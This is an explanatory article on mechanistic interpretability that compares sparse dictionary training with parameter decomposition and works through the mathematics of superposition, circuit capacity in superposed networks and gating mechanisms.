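# Sparse mechanisms versus sparse features as a criterion for decomposing neural networks

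## Features, mechanisms and the two things that can be sparse

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained neural network by its internal computations. The network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of parameters, or weights, which are numbers set by training. Researchers split the network into parts small enough to study one at a time. The most obvious parts, which are single neurons, attention heads and whole layers, often fail to match any one interpretable computation (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*). Researchers therefore use training to find better parts, which requires a criterion for a good split.

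Sparse dictionary training and parameter decomposition are two families of methods that share the criterion of sparsity, which is that only a few of many parts should matter for any one input. In sparse dictionary training the parts are features, which are directions in the network's activations, while in parameter decomposition they are mechanisms, which are pieces of the weights.

### Activations, weights and rank

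A network processes an input in layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers $a$, called its activations. A weight matrix $W$ multiplies this vector to give $Wa$, and many layers then apply a nonlinear function to the result. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The activations depend on the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

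The simplest nonzero matrix is the outer product of two vectors, $uv^\top$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $u_i v_j$. Multiplying $a$ by it gives $u(v^\top a)$, which is $u$ scaled by the inner product $v^\top a$, a measure of how far $a$ points along $v$. Researchers say that such a matrix reads the direction $v$ and writes the direction $u$. It has rank one because all its outputs lie on a single line.

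The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its outputs, and also the smallest number of outer products that sum to the matrix. A matrix with 2 rows and 5 columns has rank at most 2, so two outer products are always enough to build it. Longer sums are possible, and a sum of five can better reflect how the network uses the matrix than a sum of two does.

### Features and superposition

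A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a word being a Polish surname or an image containing a curve. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) treat features as directions in activation space. If feature $i$ has strength $x_i$ and direction $W_i$, the activation vector is the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$ They found it hard to define a feature exactly and considered three working definitions without committing to any.

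A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, but language models seem to need far more. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling (2025)* notes that such a model must represent more than fifty thousand tokens, the word fragments it processes, in a few thousand dimensions at most. In superposition, the network fits in more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular. The features then interfere, which means that one active feature makes others look slightly active as well. Sparse features interfere less often because they are seldom active.

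Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a network small enough to draw. Its input $x$ has $n$ features, each of them zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The matrix $W$ squeezes $x$ into $m$ hidden activations, $h = Wx$, with $m$ smaller than $n$. The transpose of the same matrix expands them again:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b),$$

where $b$ is a vector of adjustable offsets, the bias. Training minimises the squared difference between $x'$ and $x$, weighted by the importance of each feature. Without the ReLU, it never pays to represent more features than there are dimensions, and the network keeps the $m$ most important ones. With the ReLU and sparse inputs, superposition becomes the better solution.

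When a network with two hidden dimensions is trained on five equally important features, each active on 5% of inputs, the five columns of $W$ form a regular pentagon. Each column is the direction of one feature in the plane. *Emergent phases of superposition (2026)* calls a representation "full" when every feature has a direction, as here, and "partial" when the network superposes some features and drops others.

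The pentagon's geometry determines how much the features interfere. Suppose the columns have length 1 and only feature 1 is active, at strength 1. Before the bias and the ReLU are applied, the output is 1 for feature 1, about 0.31 for its two neighbours on the pentagon, and about −0.81 for the other two features. The ReLU removes the negative values without changing the output for feature 1. A negative bias removes the positive interference but also lowers the output for feature 1, and the trained columns are somewhat longer than 1 to compensate.

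The scheme breaks down when features are active at the same time. If features 1 and 3 are both fully active, their directions add up to a shorter vector that points along feature 2, and the network outputs feature 2 instead of either. But if the five features are independent and each is active on 5% of inputs, two or more are active together on only about 2% of inputs, which is a small loss compared with the gain of three extra features.

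### Sparse dictionary training

Because of superposition, individual neurons often respond to several unrelated features. According to *Scaling Monosemanticity (2026)*, the toy results prompted much of the effort to separate these features by dictionary learning. A dictionary here is a list of directions, usually many more than the space has dimensions, such that any activation vector can be rebuilt from a few of them.

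To find one, researchers train an auxiliary network with a single wide hidden layer. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, put the whole family into a common form. An encoder matrix turns an activation vector $x$ into latents, $z = \sigma(W_E x)$, where $\sigma$ is a function such as ReLU that sets many of them to zero. A decoder matrix turns the latents into a prediction $W_D z$ of some target vector $y$. Leaving out biases, one widely used loss is

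$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \|y - W_D z\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 \,\right].$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' absolute values, which pushes most of them towards zero. The constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily sparsity is weighted against reconstruction error. The goal is to reduce L0, the number of nonzero latents, but L0 changes only in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. The sum of absolute values is used instead. Other versions fix the number of nonzero latents directly with a top-k function, which keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero.

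The main kinds of dictionary model differ in their choice of $x$ and $y$. In a sparse autoencoder, $x$ and $y$ are the same vector, so the latents describe what the network represents at one place. In a transcoder, $x$ is the input of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the block of a language model that has a nonlinearity between two weight matrices, and $y$ is that block's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, stress that the two models differ only in the target $y$. This difference matters a great deal because a transcoder imitates a step of computation. The inner product between an earlier latent's decoder vector and a later latent's encoder vector gives the strength of the direct connection between the two latents, which is the same for every input.

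The transcoder has the harder task because it is not given its target as input. *Sparse Transformer (2026)* still found that it did better than the autoencoder on every measure in every configuration, using a network built so that the true features are known. For the autoencoder, the average cosine similarity between each true output direction and its closest match in the dictionary was between 0.365 and 0.469, where 1 would be perfect.

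A cross-layer transcoder extends the idea to the whole depth of the network. Each latent takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, write the predicted output at layer $\ell$ as

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'},$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the latents of layer $\ell'$. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all layers and a sparsity penalty. Their dictionaries had between 300,000 and 30 million latents, with on the order of a hundred active at each token. One latent can thus do work that would otherwise take a separate latent in every layer, which makes the resulting circuit diagrams much simpler.

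A decomposition can reconstruct a network's activations accurately without finding the right parts. Tang and colleagues showed that many different dictionaries can bring the reconstruction error to zero, and that some of these contain none of the true features. Similarly, Ameisen and colleagues warn that a network with transcoders in place of its MLPs may reach the same outputs as the original model by different mechanisms, so they test their circuits by perturbing the original model.

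### Mechanisms as pieces of the weights

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, start from the weights instead. Put every weight of a network into one long list, and the network becomes a single vector $\theta$ in a space with as many dimensions as there are weights. They split it into a sum of vectors of the same length,

$$\theta = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_C,$$

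and call each $P_c$ a parameter component. A component can be zero almost everywhere or spread over many neurons and several layers. If it carries out one step of the network's computation, it is a mechanism. Their illustration is a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. On an input that calls for this fact, ablating the component that holds it (setting it to zero, for instance) should change the output. On any other input the ablation should make no difference.

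Weights can go unused in more than one way. A piece of a weight matrix outputs nothing if the direction it reads is perpendicular to the current activations. The piece may also feed a ReLU neuron whose input stays negative, so that nothing passes to later layers.

Both families ask for few parts per input, but they count different things:

| | Sparse dictionary training | Parameter decomposition |
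|---|---|---|
| A part is | a latent with its direction in activation space | a component, a vector of weights |
| The parts must rebuild | the activations | the weights, when all are summed, and the output on each input, from the needed parts alone |
| A part counts as in use when | its latent is not zero | ablating it would change the output |
| Training keeps low | the number of active latents per input | the number of needed components per input |

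The third row matters most for what follows. We can see whether a latent is zero by reading its value, but whether the network needs a component is a causal question, so answering it takes an intervention or a good prediction of what an intervention would do. Parameter decomposition also requires each component to be simple. Otherwise, a single component equal to the whole network would meet the second criterion, since it would sum to the right weights and give a count of one on every input. The theoretical argument for counting components is that a network can run only a limited number of circuits at once in superposition.

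The families are less distinct than they appear in the table. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) describes a weight component by the direction it reads, the direction it writes and a gate that determines when it is active. A transcoder latent has all three, and the paper classes the transcoder as a special case of parameter decomposition. However, the paper's own method omits the training term that makes components sum to the original weights. Researchers who require that sum, as Braun and colleagues do, would not count transcoders as parameter decomposition.

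Three methods apply the second criterion. Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition in January 2025. It uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters on an input, then trains the highest-ranked few to reproduce the output. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) presented a method that splits each matrix into rank-one subcomponents and applies random amounts of ablation to those that seem unneeded. Adversarial parameter decomposition, which appeared in May 2026, adds a search for the most damaging ablations. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the work, reports in its *Paper Summary* that this method split a 67-million-parameter language model into about 10,000 subcomponents.

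### A case where the two criteria agree

In the toy model with five features and two dimensions, the two ways of counting give the same answer on most of the inputs that contain any feature at all. Braun and colleagues cut the matrix $W$ into its columns. For each feature $c$ they define

$$Z^{(c)} = W_{:,c}\, e_c^\top,$$

where $W_{:,c}$ is column $c$ and $e_c$ is the vector with a 1 in position $c$ and zeros elsewhere. This matrix reads input feature $c$ and writes that feature's direction in the plane. The five matrices sum to $W$, and each has rank one.

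Suppose only feature 3 is active. Then $Wx$ is $x_3$ times column 3, and the other four columns contribute nothing to the hidden activations. They do add interference to the output, because $W^\top$ multiplies the hidden activations by the same columns, but the bias and the ReLU remove most of it. Replacing $W$ with $Z^{(3)}$ throughout therefore gives almost the same output. One component is enough for this input, and an ideal dictionary for the hidden activations would likewise have one active latent, pointing along column 3. When each feature is active 5% of the time, about 90% of inputs with any active feature have exactly one.

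Standard matrix factorizations could not have found these pieces. Singular value decomposition, the usual method, produces at most as many parts as the rank of the matrix, which is two here.

The attribution-based method found them, with some trouble. The cosine similarity between the true and learned columns averaged 0.998, but the learned columns had only 0.893 of the true length. The two-dimensional case also worked only after a special adjustment to the attributions. In a larger version with 40 features in 10 dimensions, the similarity was 0.996 and the relative length 0.935. The stochastic method came closer, with a similarity of 1.000 in both versions and relative lengths of 0.993 and 1.010. In the small version, Bushnaq and colleagues gave it 20 subcomponents. Five each learned one column, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing.

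Features and mechanisms correspond easily in the toy model because it only stores and returns its features. In *41*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan told Lee Sharkey, who helped invent all three methods, that the first experiments seemed to him to be more about representations than mechanisms. Sharkey shared the concern and said the team had picked networks where the two correspond because the right answer was easier to know. He proposed a harder test that adds a rotation between the squeezing and expanding steps. The network would need the whole rotation on every input, whichever features were present.

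## Why computing in superposition limits how many circuits can run at once

The toy model with five features does almost no computing, so it cannot show how many mechanisms a network has room for. That depends on how a network computes with superposed features over several layers. Theorists study this by treating a large network as many small networks, called circuits, that share the same neurons. They find that the number of circuits can grow only about as fast as the number of weights, and that only a few circuits can be active on the same input. The limit on active circuits is the main theoretical reason to expect sparse mechanisms.

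### Storage alone is cheap

Suppose that $n$ neurons store $m$ features, each either on or off, as nearly perpendicular directions. According to *Some Costs of Superposition*, a post from 2024, one active feature adds noise of about $\sqrt{8\ln(m)/n}$ to every other feature. The noise from several active features partly cancels, like the steps of a random walk, so $l$ active features add only $\sqrt{l}$ times as much as one. An active feature has strength 1, and the noise has to stay below that:

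$$\sqrt{\frac{8\,l\ln m}{n}} < 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m < e^{n/8l}.$$

With 4,096 neurons and 32 features active at a time, the limit is about 8.9 million features. Doubling the number of neurons raises it to about 79 trillion.

These figures are rough. The factor $8\ln m$ comes from a bound on the worst pair of features in a good arrangement. A commenter pointed out that two random directions typically overlap by only $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the author conceded that typical and worst-case noise differ when $m$ is large. The formula is also too strict when there is little or no superposition. For 100 features in 100 neurons, it allows fewer than three to be active at once, although perpendicular directions would let all 100 be active without noise. The exponential growth is better supported because it follows from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a standard result about nearly perpendicular directions.

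Inactive features have almost no effect on this calculation, but inactive circuits have a larger one. Inactive features have zero strength, so they add nothing to the activations, and their number enters only through a logarithm.

### Packing many circuits into one network

*Circuits in Superposition*, an October 2024 post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, described a way to pack arbitrary small networks into a larger one. It miscalculated how errors spread through several layers, and a corrected construction followed in June 2025.

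The corrected version starts with $T$ circuits. Each is an MLP with $L$ layers of $d$ neurons, and circuit $t$ computes its activations at layer $l$ from those of the layer before:

$$a_t^l = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_t^l\, a_t^{l-1}).$$

The large network also has $L$ layers, each with $D$ neurons, where $d < D < Td$. It therefore has too few neurons to give every circuit its own. Only $z \ll T$ circuits are active on any one input, and every neuron in the other circuits has activation zero.

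Take $D = 4096$ and $d = 8$. With separate neurons, the network would hold 512 circuits. Suppose we want it to hold 2,000.

The construction copies each circuit neuron onto several network neurons. It first divides a layer into $d$ blocks of $D/d$ neurons, here eight blocks of 512. The first neuron of every circuit goes into the first block, the second into the second block, and so on. Two neurons of the same circuit therefore never share a network neuron, which matters because they are often active together.

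Each circuit neuron has $S$ copies, each on a different network neuron in its block. The copies are allocated so that any two circuits share at most one network neuron per block. In the example, where $S = 6$, each network neuron serves about 23 circuits. The allocation changes from layer to layer, because circuits that shared neurons in every layer would keep passing noise to each other.

Two matrices describe the copying. $E_t^l$ takes the $d$ values of circuit $t$ and writes each of them to its $S$ places in the large layer. $U_t^l$ does the reverse and averages the $S$ copies of each value, so $U_t^l = \frac{1}{S}(E_t^l)^\top$. From the second layer on, the weights of the large network are

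$$W^l = \sum_{t} E_t^l\, w_t^l\, U_t^{l-1}.$$

Each term reads one circuit's activations from the previous layer, applies that circuit's weights, and copies the result to the circuit's places in the next layer. The first layer is easier because we can choose how to place the inputs, so we don't have to read them from a superposed code.

### The overlap error

The first source of noise is that circuits share neurons. Suppose circuit $u$ is active and we read off another circuit $t$. Within a block, each of $t$'s $S$ copies has a chance of about $S/(D/d)$ of sitting on one of $u$'s neurons, so the two circuits share a neuron with probability of about $S^2d/D$. If they do, averaging over $t$'s copies picks up $1/S$ of $u$'s value. The mean square of the error, relative to $u$'s signal, is therefore

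$$\frac{S^2 d}{D}\cdot\frac{1}{S^2} = \frac{d}{D}.$$

The number of copies cancels out, so each active circuit contributes a mean square error of $d/D$. These contributions are uncorrelated, so for $z$ active circuits their mean squares add up to $zd/D$, and the typical overlap error is $\sqrt{zd/D}$. In the example, with $z = 4$, this error is 0.09, compared with a signal strength of 1.

More copies do reduce the worst-case error. A circuit that shares a neuron with every active circuit has an error of about $z/S$, so $S$ should be large compared with $z$. But more copies also make it harder to keep any two circuits from sharing more than one neuron. A block of 512 neurons contains 130,816 pairs. Each circuit uses $S(S-1)/2$ of them, and no two circuits may use the same pair, so with 2,000 circuits $S$ can be at most 11.

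### The propagation error

The larger error first appears in the second layer. An inactive circuit has zero activations, but its weights are still part of $W^l$ and are still applied to any input that reaches them.

After the first layer, the read-out of an inactive circuit should be zero, but active circuits have leaked noise into it with a mean square of $zd/D$. In the second layer, the inactive circuit's weights multiply this noise and write the result to the circuit's own neurons. Some of these also belong to an active circuit, which on average picks up a fraction $d/D$ of the mean square. One inactive circuit contributes very little in this way, but there are almost $T$ of them:

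$$T\cdot\frac{d}{D}\cdot\frac{zd}{D} = \frac{zTd^2}{D^2}.$$

The typical noise in an active circuit is $\sqrt{zTd^2/D^2}$. It grows with the square root of the total number of circuits, including inactive ones, whereas storing inactive features raises the noise only logarithmically.

If nothing blocked the noise, every layer would multiply it by about $\sqrt{Td/D}$. This factor is greater than 1 whenever the circuits have more neurons in total than the network does, which is the only case where superposition is useful. In the example it is about 2, so the noise would roughly double with each layer and soon exceed the signal.

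The construction blocks most of it with the flat part of the ReLU. The circuits are built so that a small disturbance leaves an inactive circuit's neurons at zero. A network neuron that serves only inactive circuits then stays off, and noise can pass only through the neurons that active circuits are using. It still flows from inactive circuits into active ones, but hardly at all from one inactive circuit to another. The error in inactive circuits therefore stays near $\sqrt{zd/D}$ at every depth, while active circuits pick up a fresh contribution in each layer. By layer $l$ their typical error is

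$$\sqrt{\frac{(l-1)\,zTd^2}{D^2}}.$$

The 2024 version had an error at this point. It gave each circuit a random subspace of the residual stream, a shared vector that every layer reads from and adds to. A commenter on *Circuits in Superposition* got the same noise for a single layer but found that it grew too much from one layer to the next. Part of the problem was that the matrix that wrote results back to the residual stream was a sum of separate read-outs, one for each circuit, which is very noisy. The corrected version uses plain MLPs without a residual stream and confines each circuit to a small set of neurons, which lets the ReLU stop the noise.

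### How many circuits fit

For the average computation to survive, $\sqrt{zTd^2/D^2}$ has to be small. A network that must be right for every circuit on every input needs a stricter condition. With $T$ circuits, $z$ of them active, there are a great many possible combinations, and some will be unlucky. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the largest of $N$ independent errors is about $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ times the typical one. Here $\ln N$ is roughly $z\ln T$, because each of the $z$ active circuits can be any of $T$. Leaving out constants, the worst-case error is

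$$\sqrt{\frac{z^2\ln(T)\,Td^2}{D^2}}.$$

The errors are not fully independent across inputs, because each circuit's location in the network is fixed. But when $z$ is much smaller than $T$, different inputs share only a small part of their noise.

For 2,000 circuits of width 8 in a network of width 4,096, with constants ignored, the formulas give:

| Error relative to the signal | Formula | 4 active circuits | 100 active circuits |
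|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap error | $\sqrt{zd/D}$ | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| Typical error in an active circuit, layer 2 | $\sqrt{zTd^2/D^2}$ | 0.17 | 0.87 |
| Worst-case error in an active circuit | $\sqrt{z^2\ln(T)\,Td^2/D^2}$ | 0.96 | 24 |

When four circuits are active, a typical computation is recovered well, but the one with the most error is barely recoverable. The typical error grows to almost the size of the signal when 100 circuits are active.

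Requiring the worst-case error to stay below the signal gives the capacity, up to logarithmic factors:

$$T_{\max} \approx \frac{D^2}{z^2 d^2}.$$

For $z = 4$ this is 16,384 circuits, or about 2,100 with the logarithm included. The storage formula with $zd = 32$ active neurons allows about 8.9 million features, enough for 1.1 million groups of eight. Doubling the width of the network multiplies its capacity for computing by four and its capacity for storage by almost nine million.

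The factor $z^2$ in the denominator of the capacity formula limits how many circuits can usefully run at once. Superposition is only useful if it fits in more circuits than the $D/d$ that separate neurons would hold. This requires $z$ to be less than $\sqrt{D/d}$, which is about 23 in the example. With 100 active circuits, the network could hold only about 26 circuits in superposition, compared with 512 if each had its own neurons.

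### The number of weights as a ceiling

A cleverer construction would probably do only a little better, if at all. Each circuit has $d^2$ weights per layer and the large network has $D^2$, so $T = D^2/d^2$ circuits have as many weights in total as the network that holds them. *Circuits in Superposition* argues from information theory that no construction can exceed this number. Each operation takes some minimum number of bits to specify, and the network can store those bits only in its weights. It therefore cannot carry out more distinct operations than it has weights, however many features it represents. The argument assumes that the circuits are independent, because circuits that share parts take fewer bits to describe.

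*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves a lower bound on the number of parameter bits needed to compute logic gates. The proof assumes a fixed architecture whose parameters determine which function it computes. The architecture must be able to output any given list of $m'$ pairwise ANDs in any order, where an AND gate outputs 1 when both of its inputs are 1. Each of the $m'!$ possible orders needs its own setting of the parameters, so the parameters must contain at least $\log_2(m'!)$ bits, which grows like $m'\log m'$. For 1,000 gates this is about 8,500 bits.

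If each weight holds a fixed number of bits and the network has a fixed number of $n \times n$ layers, then computing $m'$ features requires $n^2$ to be at least of the order of $m'\log m'$, so the network can compute at most about $n^2/\log n$ features. Adler and Shavit proved that this growth rate holds even if the network makes some mistakes. They also constructed a network that computes the gates exactly with about $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$ neurons, which is close to the minimum. The bound holds for any activation function and any pattern of connections, so it does not depend on how the circuits share neurons.

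*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) gives a construction that seems to break this bound. It takes $m$ on-off inputs, of which only a few are on, and computes the AND of every pair. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two of them are on. To read the AND of two inputs, we average all the neurons connected to both. Other active inputs sometimes activate the same neurons, but sparsity makes this rare and averaging reduces the effect. When the inputs are in superposition, the layer needs only $\sqrt{m}$ neurons, up to logarithmic factors, to compute roughly $m^2/2$ ANDs.

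*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why the two results are compatible. The lower bound applies to a network whose parameters must be able to select any function in a large family. Computing all pairs is one fixed function that takes few bits to describe. The paper also cautions that these results hold for very large networks. If the inputs are not in superposition, the required width grows as the eighth power of $\log m$, which is about 25 billion for a million inputs. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has since derived exact widths for single layers, including the constants.

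Depth is also a problem for gates, because each layer of ANDs passes its errors to the next. Hänni and colleagues add an error-correction layer after each layer of ANDs. This lets a network of width $n$ simulate a sparse logic circuit of width about $n^{1.5}$ and considerable depth, although Shi and colleagues note that the argument is only a proof sketch.

### What the circuits have to be like

The derivation of $D^2/(z^2d^2)$ rests on several assumptions about the circuits, some of them essential and others a matter of convenience.

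The number of circuits active at once, $z$, must be much smaller than $D/d$. Inactive circuits must also tolerate noise, so that a small disturbance in one layer doesn't change their activations in the next. Otherwise, the ReLU could not stop the noise. Many useful computations lack this tolerance, but adding two neurons to a circuit is enough to provide it.

The construction also assumes that inactive circuits have activations of exactly zero and that the weights of different circuits are uncorrelated. Both assumptions simplify the mathematics, and similar constructions should work without them. Active circuits must not amplify the noise they receive, or a deep enough circuit will eventually lose its signal. Researchers discovered this requirement only when they built an example. The framework also assumes that the circuits an input will use are fixed from the start, but in a real network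 they probably depend on what the earlier layers compute.

Each circuit should therefore use only a small fraction of the network's neurons, because a connection that lets signal through also lets noise through. Many neurons can still be active at once. In GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, about 20% of MLP neurons are active at a time, far more than the construction suggests. But a network can also block noise with pairs of neurons. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ is flat below 0 and above 1, so noise that keeps $x$ within either range doesn't change the output, even though both neurons are on when $x$ is above 1.

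### A test with hand-set weights

*Rotations in Superposition*, a post from December 2025, tested the construction by setting the weights of a network by hand. Each circuit rotates a two-dimensional vector by its own fixed angle, five times in a row. A plain rotation would not work, because it turns a small noise vector into another noise vector of the same size. The researchers therefore gave each circuit a switch $\alpha$, which is 1 if the circuit is active and 0 otherwise. For a vector $(x_1, x_2)$ of length at most 1 and an angle $\theta$, the first coordinate of the output is

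$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1\cos\theta - x_2\sin\theta + 2\alpha - 1) - \alpha.$$

If $\alpha = 1$, the expression inside the ReLU is the rotated coordinate plus 1. This is never negative, so subtracting $\alpha$ leaves the rotated coordinate. If $\alpha = 0$, the expression is −1 plus any noise that has leaked in, and the output is zero. Errors in the switch $\alpha$ could also build up across layers, so two neurons pass it from layer to layer through a function that removes small errors by returning 0 for values below 0.25 and 1 for values above 0.75.

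The network had $D = 1000$ neurons per layer and held 557 circuits of width 4, with six copies of each circuit neuron. If each circuit had its own neurons, the network would have held 250. The baseline was the error from always guessing the average vector. The average circuit's error was below this baseline for the first three rotations, or the first four if only one circuit was active.

The worst circuits failed much sooner. All 557 circuits beat the baseline for two rotations when one was active, but for only one rotation when two were active. With three active, at least one circuit failed on the first rotation.

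The theory predicted the errors well while they were small. In deeper layers, the errors grew faster than predicted because the noise became strong enough to switch on neurons that should have stayed off. Those neurons let through more noise, which switched on more neurons. The researchers called this a "seizure".

The constants missing from the formulas therefore matter a lot. With three active circuits, $\sqrt{zTd^2/D^2}$ is 0.16 in this network, slightly below the 0.17 of the earlier example that seemed safe. In a reply to a comment, one *Rotations in Superposition* author said that the framework works when $T(d/D)^2$ is below 0.004. At the tested width, that allows 250 circuits, no more than separate neurons would hold. If the same threshold applied to a network with $D = 4096$ and $d = 8$, the network could hold about 1,050 circuits, roughly twice as many as with separate neurons. The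 advantage therefore appears only in wider networks, and it grows with width. The researchers think that stronger error correction could keep the computation stable for many more layers, but they doubt that it would make room for many more circuits.

### From circuits to components

The weights of the large network are a sum with one term per circuit, and only the terms of the $z$ active circuits are necessary for any given input. If real networks work anything like this, it is worth looking for the same structure in their weights. *Circuits in Superposition* suggested that a suitable optimisation procedure might recover the individual circuits from such a sum. Braun and colleagues published their first method for doing so three months later.

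The theory also gives reasons to be careful about inferring a network's mechanisms from its activations. Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough MLP with random weights makes the AND of every pair of sparse inputs readable from its activations, so a researcher could find these features in a network that uses none of them. Circuits may also spread irregularly over the layers of a large network, in which case the activations at any one layer would contain many unfinished computations. The construction works even if the activations inside a circuit are dense, as long as few circuits are active.

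It is uncertain how closely real networks follow the theory. The theory applies to independent circuits, and a language model may store much of its knowledge without them. For example, a model could use a single mechanism for all prompts that end in "Paris" to store both that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that Paris is the capital of France. *Rotations in Superposition* offers this as a speculative explanation of how models memorise so much when independent circuits take up so much of a network's capacity. One of its authors added that in early decompositions of models such as GPT-2 Small, the number of rank-one pieces rarely exceeded the number of neurons in a layer, which is far below the theoretical maximum.

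Superposition helps only if each input needs only a few of many possible computations. The largest open question is whether real datasets are sparse in this way, and *Circuits in Superposition* acknowledges that nobody knows. If they are not, training does not favor circuits that are rarely active.

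## How features can be dense while mechanisms stay sparse

A feature is dense if it is active on a large share of inputs, and a mechanism is dense if the network needs it on a large share of inputs. One can be dense without the other. Noise in a superposed network limits how many circuits can run at once, but not how many nonzero numbers each of them handles. A feature can even be present on every input, as long as few circuits respond to it on any one input.

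### Dense vectors inside rarely active circuits

An active circuit adds noise to the other circuits in proportion to the length of its activation vector, regardless of how many entries are nonzero. For example, in a network of width 4,096, a circuit of width 8 could have an activation vector with a single entry of 1 or one with eight entries of about 0.35. Both vectors have length 1, and both add overlap noise with a mean square of about 0.002 to any other circuit.

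*Circuits in Superposition* concluded in 2024 that each circuit occupies a rarely active subspace of the large network, but that the circuit's representations within that subspace need not be sparse, or even linear.

Consider, for example, a circuit that rotates a two-dimensional vector. The vector can point anywhere in the plane, so both coordinates are usually nonzero. A dictionary could describe the vector with four latents, two of them active at a time. Another dictionary could use only one active latent at a time if each latent covered a narrow range of directions. Ten evenly spaced latents would keep the error within 18 degrees. The network performs the same single rotation whichever dictionary describes the vector.

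This kind of density is fairly mild. If four of 2,000 circuits are active on a typical input, a number inside an average circuit is nonzero on at most 0.2% of inputs, so it would also be a rare feature in a dictionary. The two criteria differ only in their counts, with up to 32 nonzero numbers compared with four active mechanisms. They differ much more when a quantity is present on every input.

### Quantities that are always present

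Every token in a text has a position, and many computations could use it. Suppose 2,000 circuits can use the position. If they all responded whenever it was nonzero, they would all be active at once and the noise would overwhelm them. The theory allows such a quantity only if most of these circuits stay at zero even when the position is nonzero, so some other condition has to switch each one on, which is called gating.

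A single ReLU can act as a gate. Let $p$ be a quantity between 0 and 1, and let $s$ be a switch that is either 0 or 1. The neuron computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(p + s - 1).$$

If $s = 1$, the output is $p$. If $s = 0$, the expression is never positive, so the output is zero for every $p$. The input $p$ can therefore be dense while the output is as sparse as the switch $s$.

In a superposed network, the gate also has to come before each circuit's own weights. In the earlier example with 2,000 circuits, each neuron is part of about 23 of them and adds up their inputs before applying the ReLU. If every circuit read the position through its own weights, the neurons of an active circuit would also pick up the readings of inactive circuits. The ReLU could not remove these readings, because those neurons are already on. All $T$ circuits, not just the active ones, would then contribute overlap noise,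 totaling about $\sqrt{Td/D}$, or twice the signal in this example.

The network can avoid this in two steps. It first copies the position onto the neurons of the active circuits, using the same weights for every circuit, while the gates hold all other neurons at zero. The next layer then applies each active circuit's own weights to its copy. The copying step runs on every input, but the circuits that use the result stay sparse. The switches must still be nearly free of noise.

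*Ping pong computation in superposition* describes a network that works this way without error, as long as exactly one circuit is active. It divides each layer into blocks of $d$ neurons. The input is a vector of $d$ numbers and codes for two blocks, $i$ and $j$. The network loads the vector into block $i$. The code for $j$ adds a large negative bias to every block of the next layer except block $j$, so only block $j$ can be active there. The weights from $i$ to $j$ carry out one layer of the circuit. The following layer sends the result back to block $i$, and so on.

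Each pair of blocks has its own weights, so the number of circuits grows with the number of pairs. Bushnaq and colleagues mention a version that fits 64 rank-one circuits into layers 21 neurons wide. The vector can be completely dense. Most of the weights in the first and last layers are wasted, because every circuit's vector has to enter and leave at the same place. The construction also doesn't extend directly to several circuits active at once.

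### What the rotation experiment tested

The switch $\alpha$ in the hand-coded rotation network of December 2025 is a gate of this kind. When $\alpha$ is 0, the circuit adds −1 to each rotated coordinate before the ReLU, so a circuit on its own would block even a full-strength vector (length 1).

However, the researchers did not test that case. They set both the switch and the vector to zero for every inactive circuit, so the gates only had to suppress interference from active circuits.

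A rough calculation suggests that the network would fail if every circuit received the same vector of length 1. Each neuron that carries the vector serves about 13 circuits, and each circuit rotates the vector by a different angle. The neuron therefore receives the sum of about 13 different coordinates, which is typically about 2.6 in size, but the negative bias can cancel only 1. About a third of the neurons that should be off would switch on. If the network first copied the vector without rotating it, each neuron would receive a single coordinate no larger than 1, which the bias could cancel.

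The gates work the same way in every circuit, so the researchers split each circuit's weight matrix into the average over all circuits, which contains the gate, and the circuit's deviation from that average, which contains the rotation. A single shared matrix carries the average. It has small negative weights between neurons that no circuit connects, which keep interference from building up in one direction.

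Gating adds a lot of error. In the researchers' error formula, the gate signal of an active circuit has a squared length of 8, compared with 1 for the rotated vector. The formula predicts a typical error after the second layer of 0.09 with one active circuit and 0.38 with two, relative to a vector of length 1. Most of the increase comes from gate signals that leak from one active circuit into the other. The measured errors agreed with the formula in the first layer when one circuit was active. With more active circuits, they were often larger than predicted.

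The researchers think the runaway errors in deeper layers started in the switches of inactive circuits. The switches of active circuits had no error in the early layers. Each circuit neuron has six copies, so an inactive circuit that shares a neuron with one active circuit picks up a switch error of about 1/6, which the gate removes because it is below 1/4. But an inactive circuit that overlaps with two active circuits at different neurons has an error of about 1/3, and part of this gets through to the next layer. When two circuits are active, this happens to between 1% and 2% of the inactive circuits.

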